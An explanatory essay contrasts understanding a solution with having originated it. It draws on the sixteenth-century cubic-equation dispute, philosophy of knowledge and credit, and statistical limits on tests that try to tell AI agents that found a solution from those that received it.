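# Understanding a solution versus having originated it

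## What separates understanding a solution from having originated it?

Originating a solution means reaching it by one's own search or reasoning, without receiving it from anyone else. Understanding a solution means being able to explain it, defend its steps and apply it to changed problems. A person who works out a method usually comes to understand it on the way, but a student can also understand a theorem by learning it from others. The difference now matters in practice because people instruct AI systems to solve problems on their own and then have to judge whether the systems did so.

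The solution of the cubic equation in sixteenth-century Italy helps define these terms. Four men knew the same rule but came by it in different ways. In the study *Le secret et la règle*, Serfati (1992) thinks that three of them (Scipione del Ferro, Niccolò Tartaglia and Girolamo Cardano) could each, with some justice, be called its inventor.

### The rule

A cubic equation, such as x³ + 6x = 20, contains the cube of the unknown number. Mathematicians had long had a general method for equations that go no higher than the square, but none for cubics. In the first printed book of algebra, published in 1494, the Italian friar Luca Pacioli judged a general rule for cubics impossible. Algebraists of the time also rejected negative numbers, so they divided what we would now write as one equation into thirteen types. The two that matter most here are x³ + px = q and x³ = px + q, where p and q are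 positive.

Tartaglia later put the rule for solving x³ + px = q into verse, which is given in English in *Niccoló Tartaglia and how to solve Cubic Equations* on MacTutor, the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics archive. The rule is to find two numbers whose difference is q and whose product is the cube of one third of p, then subtract the cube root of the smaller from the cube root of the larger. For x³ + 6x = 20, the two numbers must differ by 20 and have the product 2³ = 8, so they are √108 + 10 and √108 − 10, or about 20.39 and 0.39. Their cube roots are about 2.73 and 0.73, which differ by 2, and x = 2 solves the equation because 8 + 12 = 20.

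A person can carry out these steps with no idea why they work. The reason is an identity that holds for any two numbers u and v:

(u − v)³ + 3uv(u − v) = u³ − v³

If 3uv = p and u³ − v³ = q, then writing x for u − v turns the identity into x³ + px = q. The two numbers in the rule are u³ and v³. Nobody in the 1530s had this notation, and a proof meant cutting up a solid cube in a geometrical diagram, so it was hard to get from the rule to the reason it works.

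### Four men who held it

Del Ferro, a lecturer at the University of Bologna, discovered the rule first. Katscher (2006), in *Who Is Tartaglia Really?*, notes that reports date the discovery to about 1505 or about 1515, and explains why del Ferro never published it. A lecturer's reappointment and pay depended on public contests in which scholars set one another problems, so a method that no rival knew gave its owner an advantage. Del Ferro wrote the rule in a notebook and confided it to a few people, including his pupil Antonio Maria Fior.

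Early in 1535 Fior challenged Tartaglia, a largely self-taught teacher of arithmetic in Venice. Each man deposited thirty problems with a notary and had forty or fifty days to solve the other's list. Nordgaard (1938) prints Fior's problems in *Sidelights on the Cardan-Tartaglia Controversy*, and all of them reduce to x³ + px = q. In one, a man sells a sapphire for 500 ducats and makes a profit equal to the cube root of what he paid. Tartaglia explained, in an account that appears in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, that he had discovered the general rule only eight days before the sealed problems were due to be collected. Katscher dates the discovery to 12 February and Nordgaard to 14 February; both say he solved x³ = px + q a day later. He then solved Fior's thirty problems in two hours.

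By most accounts Fior answered none of Tartaglia's questions, though Serfati says only that he could not solve them all, and warns that Tartaglia's version of the contest is the only one to survive. Fior did badly partly because del Ferro had shown him how to handle just one type of cubic, as MacTutor's *Niccolò Tartaglia* notes, while Tartaglia had deliberately set questions of many kinds. But this can't fully explain a total failure. Nordgaard records Tartaglia's first four questions, and the third asks for a quantity that makes thirteen when four times its cube root is added, which is x³ + 4x = 13 if x is the cube root. Fior's own ninth problem was x³ + 4x = 17. If he really answered nothing, he failed on his own type of equation with a single number changed. Either he had a very weak grasp of the rule or Tartaglia, who won the contest and reported it, exaggerated.

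Cardano, a physician and mathematician in Milan, heard of the contest, tried to find the rule and failed. In January 1539 he sent a bookseller to ask Tartaglia for it. Tartaglia refused. He also refused to send the contest questions with their solutions, saying that one solved case would be enough for Cardano to see the rule. In March he relented and, after Cardano swore an oath of secrecy, gave him the verses without a proof.

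At first Cardano misread the rule. He took a third of the cube of p where it calls for the cube of a third of p, and he sent Tartaglia an example in which this reading failed. By August he had a much better objection, the equation x³ = 9x + 10. For this type the rule requires two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 27, and finding them leads to the square root of −2, which both men considered impossible. Yet the equation has an ordinary solution, 1 + √6, or about 3.45. Tartaglia replied that Cardano had "not used the good method". Serfati takes this answer as evidence that Tartaglia understood his own rule only as a recipe. But the bad answer could have been deliberate, since MacTutor also quotes a note in which Tartaglia wonders whether he can turn Cardano "away from the right track".

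Cardano's *Ars Magna* (1545) gives rules for all thirteen types of cubic, each with a geometrical proof that, in Serfati's judgement, nobody before him had established. In a passage that Huffman reproduces in *Mathematical Treasure*, Cardano acknowledges that del Ferro discovered the rule, that the contest led Tartaglia to discover it too, and that Tartaglia passed it on while "withholding the demonstration". He adds that finding a demonstration was very difficult. Tartaglia may not have had one. Serfati holds that Tartaglia never proved the rule in any case, and that he kept checking his answers by substituting them into the equation, as if he were not quite sure of his formulas.

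### A fact about the present and a fact about the past

Cardano had mastered a rule that he did not originate. Tartaglia, by his own account, found the rule himself, and he could apply it very quickly and extend it to a second type of equation within a day. But he could not prove it in the manner of Euclid, which was the standard he himself accepted. Fior had learned the procedure from del Ferro and had little mastery of it.

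The case also shows that mastery has separate parts, since Tartaglia was strong in application but weak in proof. Origination applies to a particular piece of work. Cardano received the rule but originated the proofs, so whether he "solved the cubic himself" depends on which piece is meant.

It is not always obvious what counts as receiving a solution. According to Nordgaard, Tartaglia gave the contest little thought until he heard that "a great master" had passed a solution to Fior thirty years before. So when he set to work in earnest in February 1535, he knew that an answer existed, which Pacioli's book had given him reason to doubt. Serfati thinks this knowledge made del Ferro's influence decisive, although Tartaglia never met him and del Ferro published nothing. Tartaglia still counts as having originated the rule, because nobody told him what it was. But even a rumour that a problem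 has a solution helps, and one worked example may be as good as being told the rule, as Tartaglia understood when he refused Cardano's request.

The deeper difference is that mastery of a solution grows with study and fades with neglect, while having originated it is a fact about the past that later events cannot alter. Cardano had no mastery of Tartaglia's rule in 1538, but by 1545 he understood it better than anyone else in Europe. He still had not discovered it. Tartaglia would have remained its discoverer even if he had forgotten every line of the verses in which he described it.

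Understanding a solution and having originated it are therefore shown by different kinds of evidence. In 1542 or 1543 (the sources disagree), Cardano travelled to Bologna with his assistant Lodovico Ferrari to see Annibale della Nave, del Ferro's son-in-law, who had inherited del Ferro's notebook. According to MacTutor, the visitors first satisfied della Nave that they could solve the cubic, and he showed them del Ferro's papers in return. Their demonstration was sound evidence that they had mastered the rule, though neither of them had found it. The papers were evidence of who had held it first. In a letter of 1547, quoted in MacTutor's *Scipione del Ferro*, Ferrari described a little book in del Ferro's own hand, written long before, that contained the discovery. Del Ferro had died in 1526, nine years before Tartaglia's contest. Cardano concluded that the rule was not Tartaglia's alone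 to keep secret, and he published it.

The notebook, which has since disappeared, showed that del Ferro had the rule before Tartaglia did, but not how he got it. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Ferro (or Ferreo, Dal Ferro, Del Ferro), Scipione* (2008) mentions several attempts to reconstruct his method and states that the real one is unknown. Nordgaard even leaves open whether del Ferro derived the rule at all or came across it in an Arab work. Being the first person known to have a solution makes it likely, but not certain, that one originated it.

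Historians sometimes argue from a person's ability instead of from documents. History News Network's *A Mathematical Duel in 16th Century Venice (Excerpt)*, taken from the book *The Secret Formula*, argues that Fior was an expert in accounts with little feeling for abstraction, so he could hardly have discovered such a rule and somebody must have given it to him. The conclusion is surely right, but Tartaglia also reports that Fior said someone had given him the rule. Without that report, the argument would be weaker than it looks, because Tartaglia could not prove the rule either and still found it.

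In February 1539, Cardano sent Tartaglia two questions, with their solutions under separate cover. His letter, which MacTutor reproduces, told Tartaglia to return his own answers before the messenger handed over the solutions, so that he could not claim to have solved questions that had defeated him. Cardano relied on this order of events, which left Tartaglia nothing to copy, rather than on questioning him afterwards about how well he understood the answers.

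Mathematicians of later centuries could mostly ignore the distinction. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, an essay on AI and mathematics, Gamburd (2026) writes that publication used to announce a result, identify its contributors, and demonstrate that somebody understood it, all at once. Nobody had to separate them, because only a human mind that understood a deep theorem could produce one. These functions were already separate in the *Ars Magna*, which predates the period Gamburd has in mind. In it, Cardano announced the rule still usually called Cardano's formula and demonstrated that he understood it. Other men had found the rule, and readers learned this only because he chose to tell them.

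### Two agents and one algorithm

The same situation arises with AI systems. A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it can answer questions and write other programs this way. It gets this ability from training, which adjusts the billions of numbers inside the program, first using a huge body of existing text and then, usually, rewards for good answers. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to open files, run code or search the web, and it works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Whoever sets it to work supplies a goal specification, the statement, reward or test that defines what the agent should achieve and what counts as success.

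Suppose a delivery firm asks two agents built on the same language model to each devise, on its own, an algorithm for loading parcels into vans with less wasted space than the firm's current method leaves. The first agent tries an approach that fails on long parcels and another that takes hours to run, then combines parts of both, and after many attempts has an algorithm that works. The second agent looks through the folders on its machine and finds a file in which an engineer wrote out the same algorithm a year earlier. It studies the file, runs the algorithm on small examples, works out what each step is for, and considers what would happen if the vans differed in size.

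Both agents submit the same algorithm. An examiner from the firm asks them why the largest parcels go in first, which step would fail if some parcels could not lie on their sides, and how they would repair it. Both agents answer every question correctly. The agent that read the file is in roughly the same position as Cardano in 1545, able to explain a solution it did not originate, except that Cardano named his sources.

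The examiner has given the agents a final-state test, which covers only the finished solution and the agent's current behavior, not how the agent reached the solution. Running the algorithm on a thousand recorded van loads would also be a final-state test. Such tests suit the half of the firm's goal specification about reducing wasted space. The other half, the words "by itself", concerns how the solution was reached. Only one agent met that condition, but the code and answers available to the firm do not differ between the two.

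Both agents pass in the example by stipulation. Real agents might not be so evenly matched, since searching for a solution may teach an agent things that studying a file does not. The firm could also have kept a record of what each agent opened and ran. Whether anyone can test for origination, by examining the agent or by gathering other evidence, is therefore an open question. If nobody can, or if the test would be too burdensome for most to use, what should the firm ask for instead of a solution that the agent found by itself?

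## Why would anyone require an agent to find the solution itself?

The delivery firm could have had the engineer's algorithm by letting its agent open a folder. It has a reason to forbid this only if it wants something besides a good way of loading vans, and often people don't. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) describe using AI agents to collect open questions from research papers in Banach space theory, a branch of mathematics that deals largely with infinite-dimensional spaces, and to try to answer them. They wanted to close gaps in the literature. One useful outcome was to discover that known results already contained the answer, since an existing answer serves that purpose as well as a new one.

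People who require an agent to find a solution itself may want to measure what it can discover, train it, confirm a result, keep it away from a certain source, or decide who deserves credit. These purposes have different requirements, and some can be met without the agent originating the solution.

### Five purposes

Whoever sets a test problem usually has the answer already, so the system's answer is useful only as evidence of how the system would do on a problem that nobody has solved. It is no longer good evidence if the system has seen the solution. The makers of benchmarks, which are sets of problems for comparing AI systems, therefore try to hide the answers. Acuaviva and Acuaviva describe several examples. One part of FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed. First Proof uses questions that mathematicians had answered in their own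 work and that had never appeared online, and its organisers released the first ten while holding back the answers for a time. IMProofBench keeps its problems private but lets systems search the web, so "unaided" there means only that the system hasn't been given the solution. All three test what a system can do now, and a solution is evidence of that ability only if the system originated it.

A teacher who sets a textbook exercise also has no use for the answer. The teacher wants the student to become better at solving problems, which is a present ability that new exercises can test later. If the student could become just as good by reading worked solutions, the teacher would lose nothing. How an answer is found matters more when training an AI system by reward, because a reward tends to strengthen whatever behavior earned it. If opening the engineer's file earns the same reward as working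 out the algorithm, the system may simply get better at looking for files. The trainer therefore has to care how the system reached each rewarded answer, but only because this affects what the system can do afterwards.

A second derivation helps confirm an answer if it is done independently. Suppose one derivation in ten contains an error that spoils its answer. If a second agent copies the first one's answer, their agreement adds no information, and the chance of error is still one in ten. If the second agent works independently and is equally fallible, both are wrong in one case out of 100 and both are right in 81. Even if two wrong answers always matched, an answer they agreed on would be wrong in only one case out of 82.

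This calculation depends on a fact about the past, but a weaker one than origination. The second agent might have taken its answer from an engineer at another company who had solved the problem separately, and the confirmation would be just as good. Nor is it enough that the agents did not copy from each other, since two agents built on the same language model may tend to make the same mistakes. Proofs are partly an exception, because a reader can sometimes see their independence on the page. The model that Acuaviva and Acuaviva used, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, produced two proofs of one theorem, and they judge the central arguments different enough to count as separate methods. An error in a step that only the first proof uses can't spoil the second, whoever or whatever wrote it. (They have fully checked only the first.)

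A firm may also want to keep an agent away from a particular source, such as a competitor's confidential code. The agent could then comply by copying its algorithm from a public textbook, but not if it read the competitor's code, even if it found the code useless and devised its own method. Cardano's oath to Tartaglia worked similarly. Cardano believed that having a second source for the rule was enough to release him, although he had not discovered the rule himself.

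Credit is the purpose most closely tied to the past, because people receive it for what they did. Acuaviva and Acuaviva point out that jobs, fellowships and grants depend on it. They worry that if colleagues think less of a theorem because an AI system helped to find it, and hidden help is hard to detect, authors who hide the help will gain an advantage over those who disclose it. Researchers may also keep their best ideas away from AI systems for fear of losing the credit. Acuaviva and Acuaviva propose judging a theorem on its content while still requiring authors to disclose how it came about. This seems right about the theorem, but a hiring committee has to judge the candidate. Even if it agrees that AI help makes the theorem no worse, it may want to know what the candidate is likely to prove next, so the incentive to hide the help would remain. The committee could learn much of this by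 asking the candidate to explain the work and try a new problem, but a jury awarding a prize for discovery would still need to know who made the discovery.

| Purpose | What has to be true | Past or present? | Would mastery of a received solution do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring what a system can discover | The system had no access to the solution before producing it | Past, as evidence of a present ability | No |
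| Training the skill of solving | The system can solve new problems afterwards | Present, though the past matters in choosing which answers to reward | Only if the skill comes with it |
| Confirming a result | The second derivation does not depend on the first | Past, but someone other than the agent may have originated it | Only if it came from a separate source |
| Avoiding a forbidden source | The agent did not open or use that source | Past, but origination is irrelevant | Yes, if the source was a permitted one |
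| Assigning credit for a discovery | The person or system made the discovery | Past | No, though it may earn credit for the explanation |

The firm needs to know which of these it is after before it can word its goal well.

### Coffee from a good machine

For all five purposes, origination is useful as a means to something else. It might also be good in itself, in which case a solution one has found would be worth more than the same solution received from others, even if one had mastered it equally well either way. Philosophers have long discussed a similar question, which is why knowledge is better than true belief. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates observes that a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as surely as one who knows the way.

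Reliabilist theories define knowledge as true belief that comes from a reliable process, such as good eyesight or careful reasoning. Zagzebski argues in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* that reliability cannot explain why knowledge is more valuable than true belief alone. A reliable espresso machine is good only because espresso is good, and a tap that drips reliably is not good at all. Once the espresso is in the cup, it tastes the same whether or not the machine is reliable. Zagzebski adds that the coffee would be no better if the machine were valuable for some other reason, or if we gave the machine credit for making it.

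Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of the result swamps the value of its source. It also applies to the two agents in the delivery example, since the parcels fit equally well whichever agent supplied the algorithm.

But the argument concerns only a single cup of coffee. Anyone who wants another cup tomorrow should prefer the reliable machine. Similarly, a firm that expects new problems should prefer an agent that can search for solutions. The firm therefore has a reason to value the ability to originate solutions, but not to value this particular solution more because the agent originated it.

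The principle behind the argument is also disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, the principle is that a property valuable only as a means to some good adds no value once that good is present. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis reply that such a property should then also add no value when the good does not result. If good evidence is valuable only as a means to true belief, it would add no value to beliefs that are already true, or to false ones, which it failed to make true. Good evidence would then never make any belief better, which is hard to accept. Other philosophers have criticised this reasoning.

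Berit Brogaard objects more directly that a valuable cause can pass value on to its effect. The standard example of value that comes from history is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which people value for its own sake and above an exact replica. The example shows that origins can add value, but a dress is a single object and a solution is not. If del Ferro's lost notebook turned up, people would treasure it like the dress, but the rule inside would be the same one found in any algebra textbook that covers it.

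### Two identical papers

Hadari and Koberda (2026) raise the same question about mathematics in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*. They imagine two identical papers, one that a person wrote without AI and one that an AI system generated entirely, and ask why it matters which is which. The question arose in late September 2026, when one of them gave a journal a brief opinion on a paper by a prominent author. As he read, he began to suspect that an AI system had produced all of it, and a vague note acknowledging AI help did not settle the matter. He uses AI in his own research, and the usual complaints about plagiarism or errors did not explain his unease, but he felt that the paper should meet different standards from one written without AI.

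Hadari and Koberda answer that the two papers offer the same knowledge, but readers can no longer assume that the author understood the work, as they could in the period Gamburd describes. They admit that this assumption was never completely safe. One mathematician may reach a result by mechanical manipulation, with little grasp of what it means, while another studies an AI-generated result deeply and explains its significance. Readers who want an author who understands the work would prefer the second mathematician, so the origin of a proof is a poor guide to whether its author understands it.

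They also count refuted conjectures and failed strategies as part of mathematical work, because these can lead to new questions and definitions. The person behind the first paper may therefore have useful knowledge that the paper doesn't contain. But this is a reason to want a record of the search, and an AI system could supply one too.

### Achievement and credit

A stronger case for origination starts with the solver instead of the solution. Ernest Sosa compares a person forming a belief to an archer. In a version adapted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value*, an archer who aims badly, sneezes and happens to hit the target succeeds but deserves no credit. If she hits it because she shot well, her success is an achievement. Sosa, John Greco and others hold that knowledge is also an achievement, because the person reaches the truth through intellectual ability, and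 that achievements are valuable for their own sake in a way that lucky successes are not. By this reasoning, Tartaglia's discovery of the rule had a value that was missing when Fior received it, and that would have been missing even if Fior had gone on to master the rule completely.

Zagzebski's own, related solution is that believing is more like performing an act than making a product, and that an act can be better for having a good motive. She emphasises love of truth, but this motive gives origination no clear advantage, because a student who works through a proof may love the truth as much as its discoverer did.

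Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. She denies that knowledge itself is an achievement, because competence already requires knowledge and the definition would become circular. She explains why difficulty is good by drawing on perfectionism, the theory that value lies in exercising characteristic human capacities. Difficult tasks exercise one of these, the will. *The Competition Account of Achievement‐Value* offers a rival view, in which difficulty depends on how hard other people would have to work to compete, so even a lucky success can be a valuable achievement. The two accounts could disagree about Tartaglia. If the rule came to him easily, Bradford would have to value his discovery less than if he had struggled, whereas on the rival account it matters more that the same problem defeated Cardano.

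Both accounts help explain why a person might want to solve a problem without help, and why hearing the answer can spoil a puzzle. They give much less reason to require an AI agent to find the solution itself. If the value lies in exercising a human capacity or in making someone's life go better, an agent's search has that value only if the agent has a will, or a life that can go well. A firm that wants its vans loaded doesn't need to decide whether the agent has either.

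In *Knowledge and credit*, Lackey (2008) argues against the idea that knowledge is always an achievement of the person who has it. In her example, Morris arrives at a railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, who knows the city extremely well, tells him it is two blocks east. Morris now knows where the tower is, but the passer-by's abilities explain Morris's success far better than Morris's own do.

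Greco replies that Morris deserves credit for being able to tell good informants from bad ones, and that speaker and hearer can share the credit. Lackey answers that Morris can tell a sober adult from a drunk one but not an honest stranger from a competent-looking liar, so his judgement explains little. If knowledge required finer discrimination than Morris has, we would rarely know the name or occupation of anyone we had just met. Riggs (2008), in *Two problems of easy credit*, instead tries to separate credit as praise from credit as attributability, which would let us attribute the true belief to Morris without praising him.

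Lackey also argues that no standard of credit can give the verdicts its defenders need. Fiona sees a barn and correctly believes that it is one, unaware that it is the only real barn in an area full of fake fronts. Defenders of the credit view are supposed to say that she was lucky and deserves no credit. But her eyesight did much more to produce her true belief than Morris's choice of informant did to produce his, so a standard strict enough to deny Fiona credit would deny it to Morris too. This argument is weaker than the Chicago example because many people do not share the verdict on Fiona. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites one study in which over 80 per cent of participants thought that people in such cases have knowledge. A defender of the credit view could therefore give Fiona credit, but would still have to explain Morris's case.

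The agent that studied the engineer's file did more than Morris, but the algorithm was still good because the engineer had designed it well. The agent can know that the algorithm works, and why, while the engineer deserves most of the credit for the design.

### Whether understanding can be handed over

Morris acquired his knowledge from one sentence, but it is less clear that understanding can be passed on this way. In an example from Carter and Duncan Pritchard, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a skilled guitarist tells an amateur how to play a tricky riff. The amateur now knows of a way to play it but still can't. Mastery of a solution is partly like this because it includes the ability to defend and adapt the steps. Tartaglia's verses likewise gave Cardano the rule, but not the mastery he later had.

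Pritchard holds that understanding, unlike knowledge, is an achievement of the person who has it. Whiting, in *Epistemic value and achievement*, argues that coming to understand something need not be an achievement. Simple cases support Whiting's view. A passenger who hears that the train is late because a tree has fallen on the line understands the delay without effort. A long argument is different, because the listener has to see how its many parts bear on one another. A good teacher can make this much easier by pointing out the connections, but the listener still has to grasp them.

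Acuaviva and Acuaviva did a lot of this kind of work on the longest of their five main results. The model's argument had the right structure and most of the technical content, but it left some parts as sketches and used some terms before defining them. They reorganised the argument, made the sketched parts precise and completed the proof, which fills about fifty pages with its introduction. The main ideas came from the model, but understanding and completing the proof was difficult and required competence, so it fits Bradford's definition of an achievement. They ended up with a proof that other people could check and learn from, and they understood it themselves.

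They insist that responsibility for an AI-assisted result must stay with people who can explain, defend and correct it. They compare a proof that nobody understands to software whose code is public but whose design nobody understands, which makes it hard to repair or extend. The delivery firm would have the same trouble with a loading algorithm that nobody could explain, even if an agent had discovered it by itself.

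## Can any test of the finished state show who found a solution?

The delivery firm's two agents were assumed to be evenly matched. With real agents, there is a general argument that harder questions would not help an examiner tell them apart if the one that read the file had studied it well enough.

### The indistinguishability argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A final-state test gives the examiner only the finished solution and the agent's present behavior.
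2. With enough study, an agent that received a solution can come to behave exactly like one that originated it, giving every possible answer to every possible question with the same probability.
3. Every result of the test is then equally probable whichever of the two agents takes it.
4. A result that is equally probable under two hypotheses is no evidence for either of them.

Once a recipient has studied a solution enough to behave just as its originator would, no result from a test of the finished state is evidence about who found it. This follows mostly from definitions and elementary probability, but whether study can bring a recipient that far is open to dispute.

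That part of the argument also assumes that the recipient hides the source or has lost track of it. Otherwise, the examiner could ask, "Did you find this yourself?", and an honest recipient would say no. Cardano, who named his sources, would have failed such a test.

### How far a test can separate two histories

Perfect agreement between the agents is an idealisation. A real recipient will probably do a little worse on some questions and perhaps better on others, and statisticians have a way to measure how much this can help the examiner. Let x stand for a complete transcript of the test. Write P_O(x) for the probability that an originator produces this transcript and P_R(x) for the probability that a recipient does. The total variation distance between the two is

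TV = ½ Σ |P_O(x) − P_R(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible transcripts. The distance is 0 if the two agents produce every transcript equally often, and 1 if no transcript that one of them can produce is possible for the other. It also sets a limit on any marking scheme. However the examiner turns transcripts into passes and fails, the pass rates of originators and recipients cannot differ by more than TV.

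Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, uses this distance to ask how well any program could tell AI-written essays from human ones, and his reasoning carries over to originators and recipients. Suppose the two histories are equally likely beforehand. The best an examiner can do is to name whichever history makes the transcript more probable, which will be a mistake whenever the less probable history is the true one. Adding up these mistakes over all transcripts gives

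smallest average error = ½ (1 − TV)

If a test yields only a pass or a fail, and originators pass 95% of the time while recipients pass 93%, then the total variation distance (TV) between their results is 0.02. Using only these results, even the best possible examiner would be wrong about who found the solution 49% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, because the two groups perform so similarly.

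A live examiner has one advantage over someone who reads a finished essay, because each question can depend on the last answer. Schnell points out that this freedom cannot make the best available test worse and may make it much better. In effect, the examiner chooses among many tests, each with its own total variation distance. But if a recipient matches the originator on every line of questioning, all of these distances are zero and choosing among the tests doesn't help.

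Asking more questions helps only if originators and recipients still differ in how well they answer. If each question were an independent trial that originators pass 95% of the time and recipients 93%, an examiner would need about 1,500 questions to misclassify no more than 5% of either group, and recipients could keep studying in the meantime.

### What a pass is worth

An examiner usually wants to know how probable it is that an agent originated the solution, given that it passed. Bayes' theorem supplies the answer. With even odds beforehand and the pass rates above, it is

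0.95 / (0.95 + 0.93) ≈ 0.505

so a pass moves the probability of origination from 50% to about 50.5%. Now suppose that the recipients have barely looked at the solution and pass only 20% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%.

| Recipients taking the test | Their pass rate | Probability of origination after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unprepared | 20% | 83% | 6% |
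| Half unprepared, half well prepared | 56.5% | 63% | 10% |
| All well prepared | 93% | 50.5% | 42% |

The rows differ only in the recipients' preparation, which determines whether the test is informative or nearly worthless. The test detects a lack of mastery, so it misses recipients who have mastered the solution and would reject an originator who had forgotten it. An examiner who reuses questions or announces them in advance gives recipients a reason to prepare, which makes a pass weaker evidence that someone originated the solution.

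The starting odds matter too. Schnell imagines a detector that correctly classifies 95% of AI-written essays and 95% of human ones. If half of all essays are AI-written, a positive result is right 95% of the time, but if only one essay in a hundred is, it is right about 16% of the time. Similarly, if only one agent in ten originates its solution, a pass raises the probability of origination from 10% to about 35% when the recipients are unprepared, but only to 10.2% when they are well prepared.

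A single result can still be decisive. Suppose the engineer's file contains a meaningless variable name and the second agent leaves it in the algorithm. No originator would have chosen the same name, so finding it proves that the agent received the solution. If 2% of recipients make such a slip and originators never do, TV is again 0.02, and the absence of a slip raises the probability of origination only from 50% to 50.5%. To prove origination, the finished state would have to contain something that no recipient could produce.

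### Russell, Davidson and Block

Bertrand Russell observed that the world could have begun five minutes ago, complete with people who "remembered" a past that never happened. Events at different times have no logically necessary connection, so nothing that happens now could disprove this. Russell's point applies to a solver's memories as well as its skills. An agent's description of a week of failed attempts is present behavior, and Russell remarked that even a gramophone, with suitable records, might relate the incidents of its past.

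Taken strictly, Russell's case proves too much, because a world five minutes old could also contain del Ferro's notebook, and the same doubt would apply to every historical document. Russell used the hypothesis only to analyse memory and did not ask anyone to take it seriously. The indistinguishability argument depends on a much more ordinary possibility, that somebody gave the agent the answer. This happens often enough that an examiner has to consider it.

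Donald Davidson imagined lightning destroying his body while, by coincidence, turning a dead tree in a swamp into his exact physical replica. In the passage, partly reprinted in Language Log's *Retraction Watch*, Swampman greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. "No one can tell the difference," Davidson says, but he insists that there is one. He argues that Swampman cannot recognise friends he has never met, and means nothing by the word "house" because he never learned it.

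Davidson's case suggests that a difference in history can be real even if no examination reveals it. His claims about meaning are more controversial, but origination does not depend on them. An agent that studied the engineer's file learned the algorithm from someone else, so even by Davidson's standards it could understand what it says. *Why ‘Swampman’ would not even get as far as thinking* objects that the story ignores its own details, since Swampman appears suddenly and in a different place from Davidson. Swampman might well notice that he is standing where he seems to remember a tree, and a good examiner looks for this kind of mismatch.

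In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argues against the idea that intelligence is nothing more than the ability to respond sensibly. He criticizes a version of the Turing test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so a huge team of programmers could, in principle, list all those in which one side's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, a machine with this list finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it searches again for conversations that match everything typed so far.

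This machine would pass, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how it came about. Hanoch Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behavior, not in its inner processes.

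Whichever of them is right, the machine is a bigger problem for tests of understanding than for tests of origin. It can answer questions about an algorithm without understanding any of it, whereas the agent that studied the file understands the algorithm very well. The machine is also extremely impractical. A ten-question examination with a thousand possible questions at each turn could run in 10³⁰ different ways, and the programmers would need a sensible reply for each. Any real recipient would find it far easier to understand the solution.

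### Looking inside the solver

Anyone who opened Block's machine would find the list. An examiner might similarly look inside an AI agent, though this would go beyond a final-state test as the first premise defines it. The total variation bound would still apply, but the distance may be larger because the examiner can observe more.

Examining the weights, the numbers inside a language model, would not show which of the firm's two agents found the solution. Both agents run on the same model, and its weights do not normally change during use, so the agents' weights were identical before the work and remain identical after it. The agents differ in the text that each has read and written during the task, but this text is a record of the work, and somebody may delete it.

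Weights could be more revealing if the solution had been in one model's training data but not in another's. Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how each example would change the weights, and applies the average change. Different batches can produce the same average. For example, two examples that would change a weight by 1 and 5 produce an average change of 3, and so do two examples that would change it by 2 and 4.

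*Machine Unlearning* (2019) notes that models trained on different data do not necessarily have different weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, turned this into a problem for companies that must remove a person's data from a model and prove that they have done so. They considered two datasets whose examples come at random from the same source. If the change from a single example has variance σ², the average over a batch of b examples has variance σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that this average lies at least a distance ε from its expected value is at most

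σ² / (bε²)

As the batches grow, the changes from both datasets cluster around the same values. For any fixed tolerance, the probability that one dataset can replace the other throughout training approaches 1.

Thudi and colleagues also tried this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For training steps that had used a particular image, they drew many random batches without it and kept the batch whose effect was closest to the original. The substitute batch left the weights within a distance of 0.0001 of the real ones, and within about 0.000001 when the batches were large. They concluded that an auditor cannot use the final weights or a log of the steps leading to them to prove which data a company used, and so has to check the training process itself.

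This shows that a model's training history cannot always be inferred from its weights, but not that it never can be. The experiment replaced one digit among 60,000 with similar ones. A worked solution to a hard problem may have no such substitute, and in that case training on it could produce weights that would be very unlikely to arise without it.

Producing a convincing false log is also harder than the small distances suggest. A verifier can recompute the steps, but even an honest log may not match exactly, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. The verifier therefore has to tolerate tiny errors. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured these errors and found that existing forgeries miss by much more, often by several orders of magnitude, which makes them easy to detect. A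 better forger would need valid examples with almost exactly the right effect. For images, whose pixel values must lie between 0 and 255, Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding such examples may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes new defences against two known forging methods.

### Work that shows in the solution

The solution itself might show that somebody worked for it. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from a short description. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A record of a million coin tosses is also shallow, because it has no short description and a program can only store the whole record and print it. A deep object has a short description but takes a long time to compute from it.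 A table of the best possible loadings for thousands of vans would be deep if every short program that produces it had to try an enormous number of arrangements.

Formally, an object has depth d with significance s if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than it needs to be. These faster programs are longer because they must contain results that a slower one would compute.

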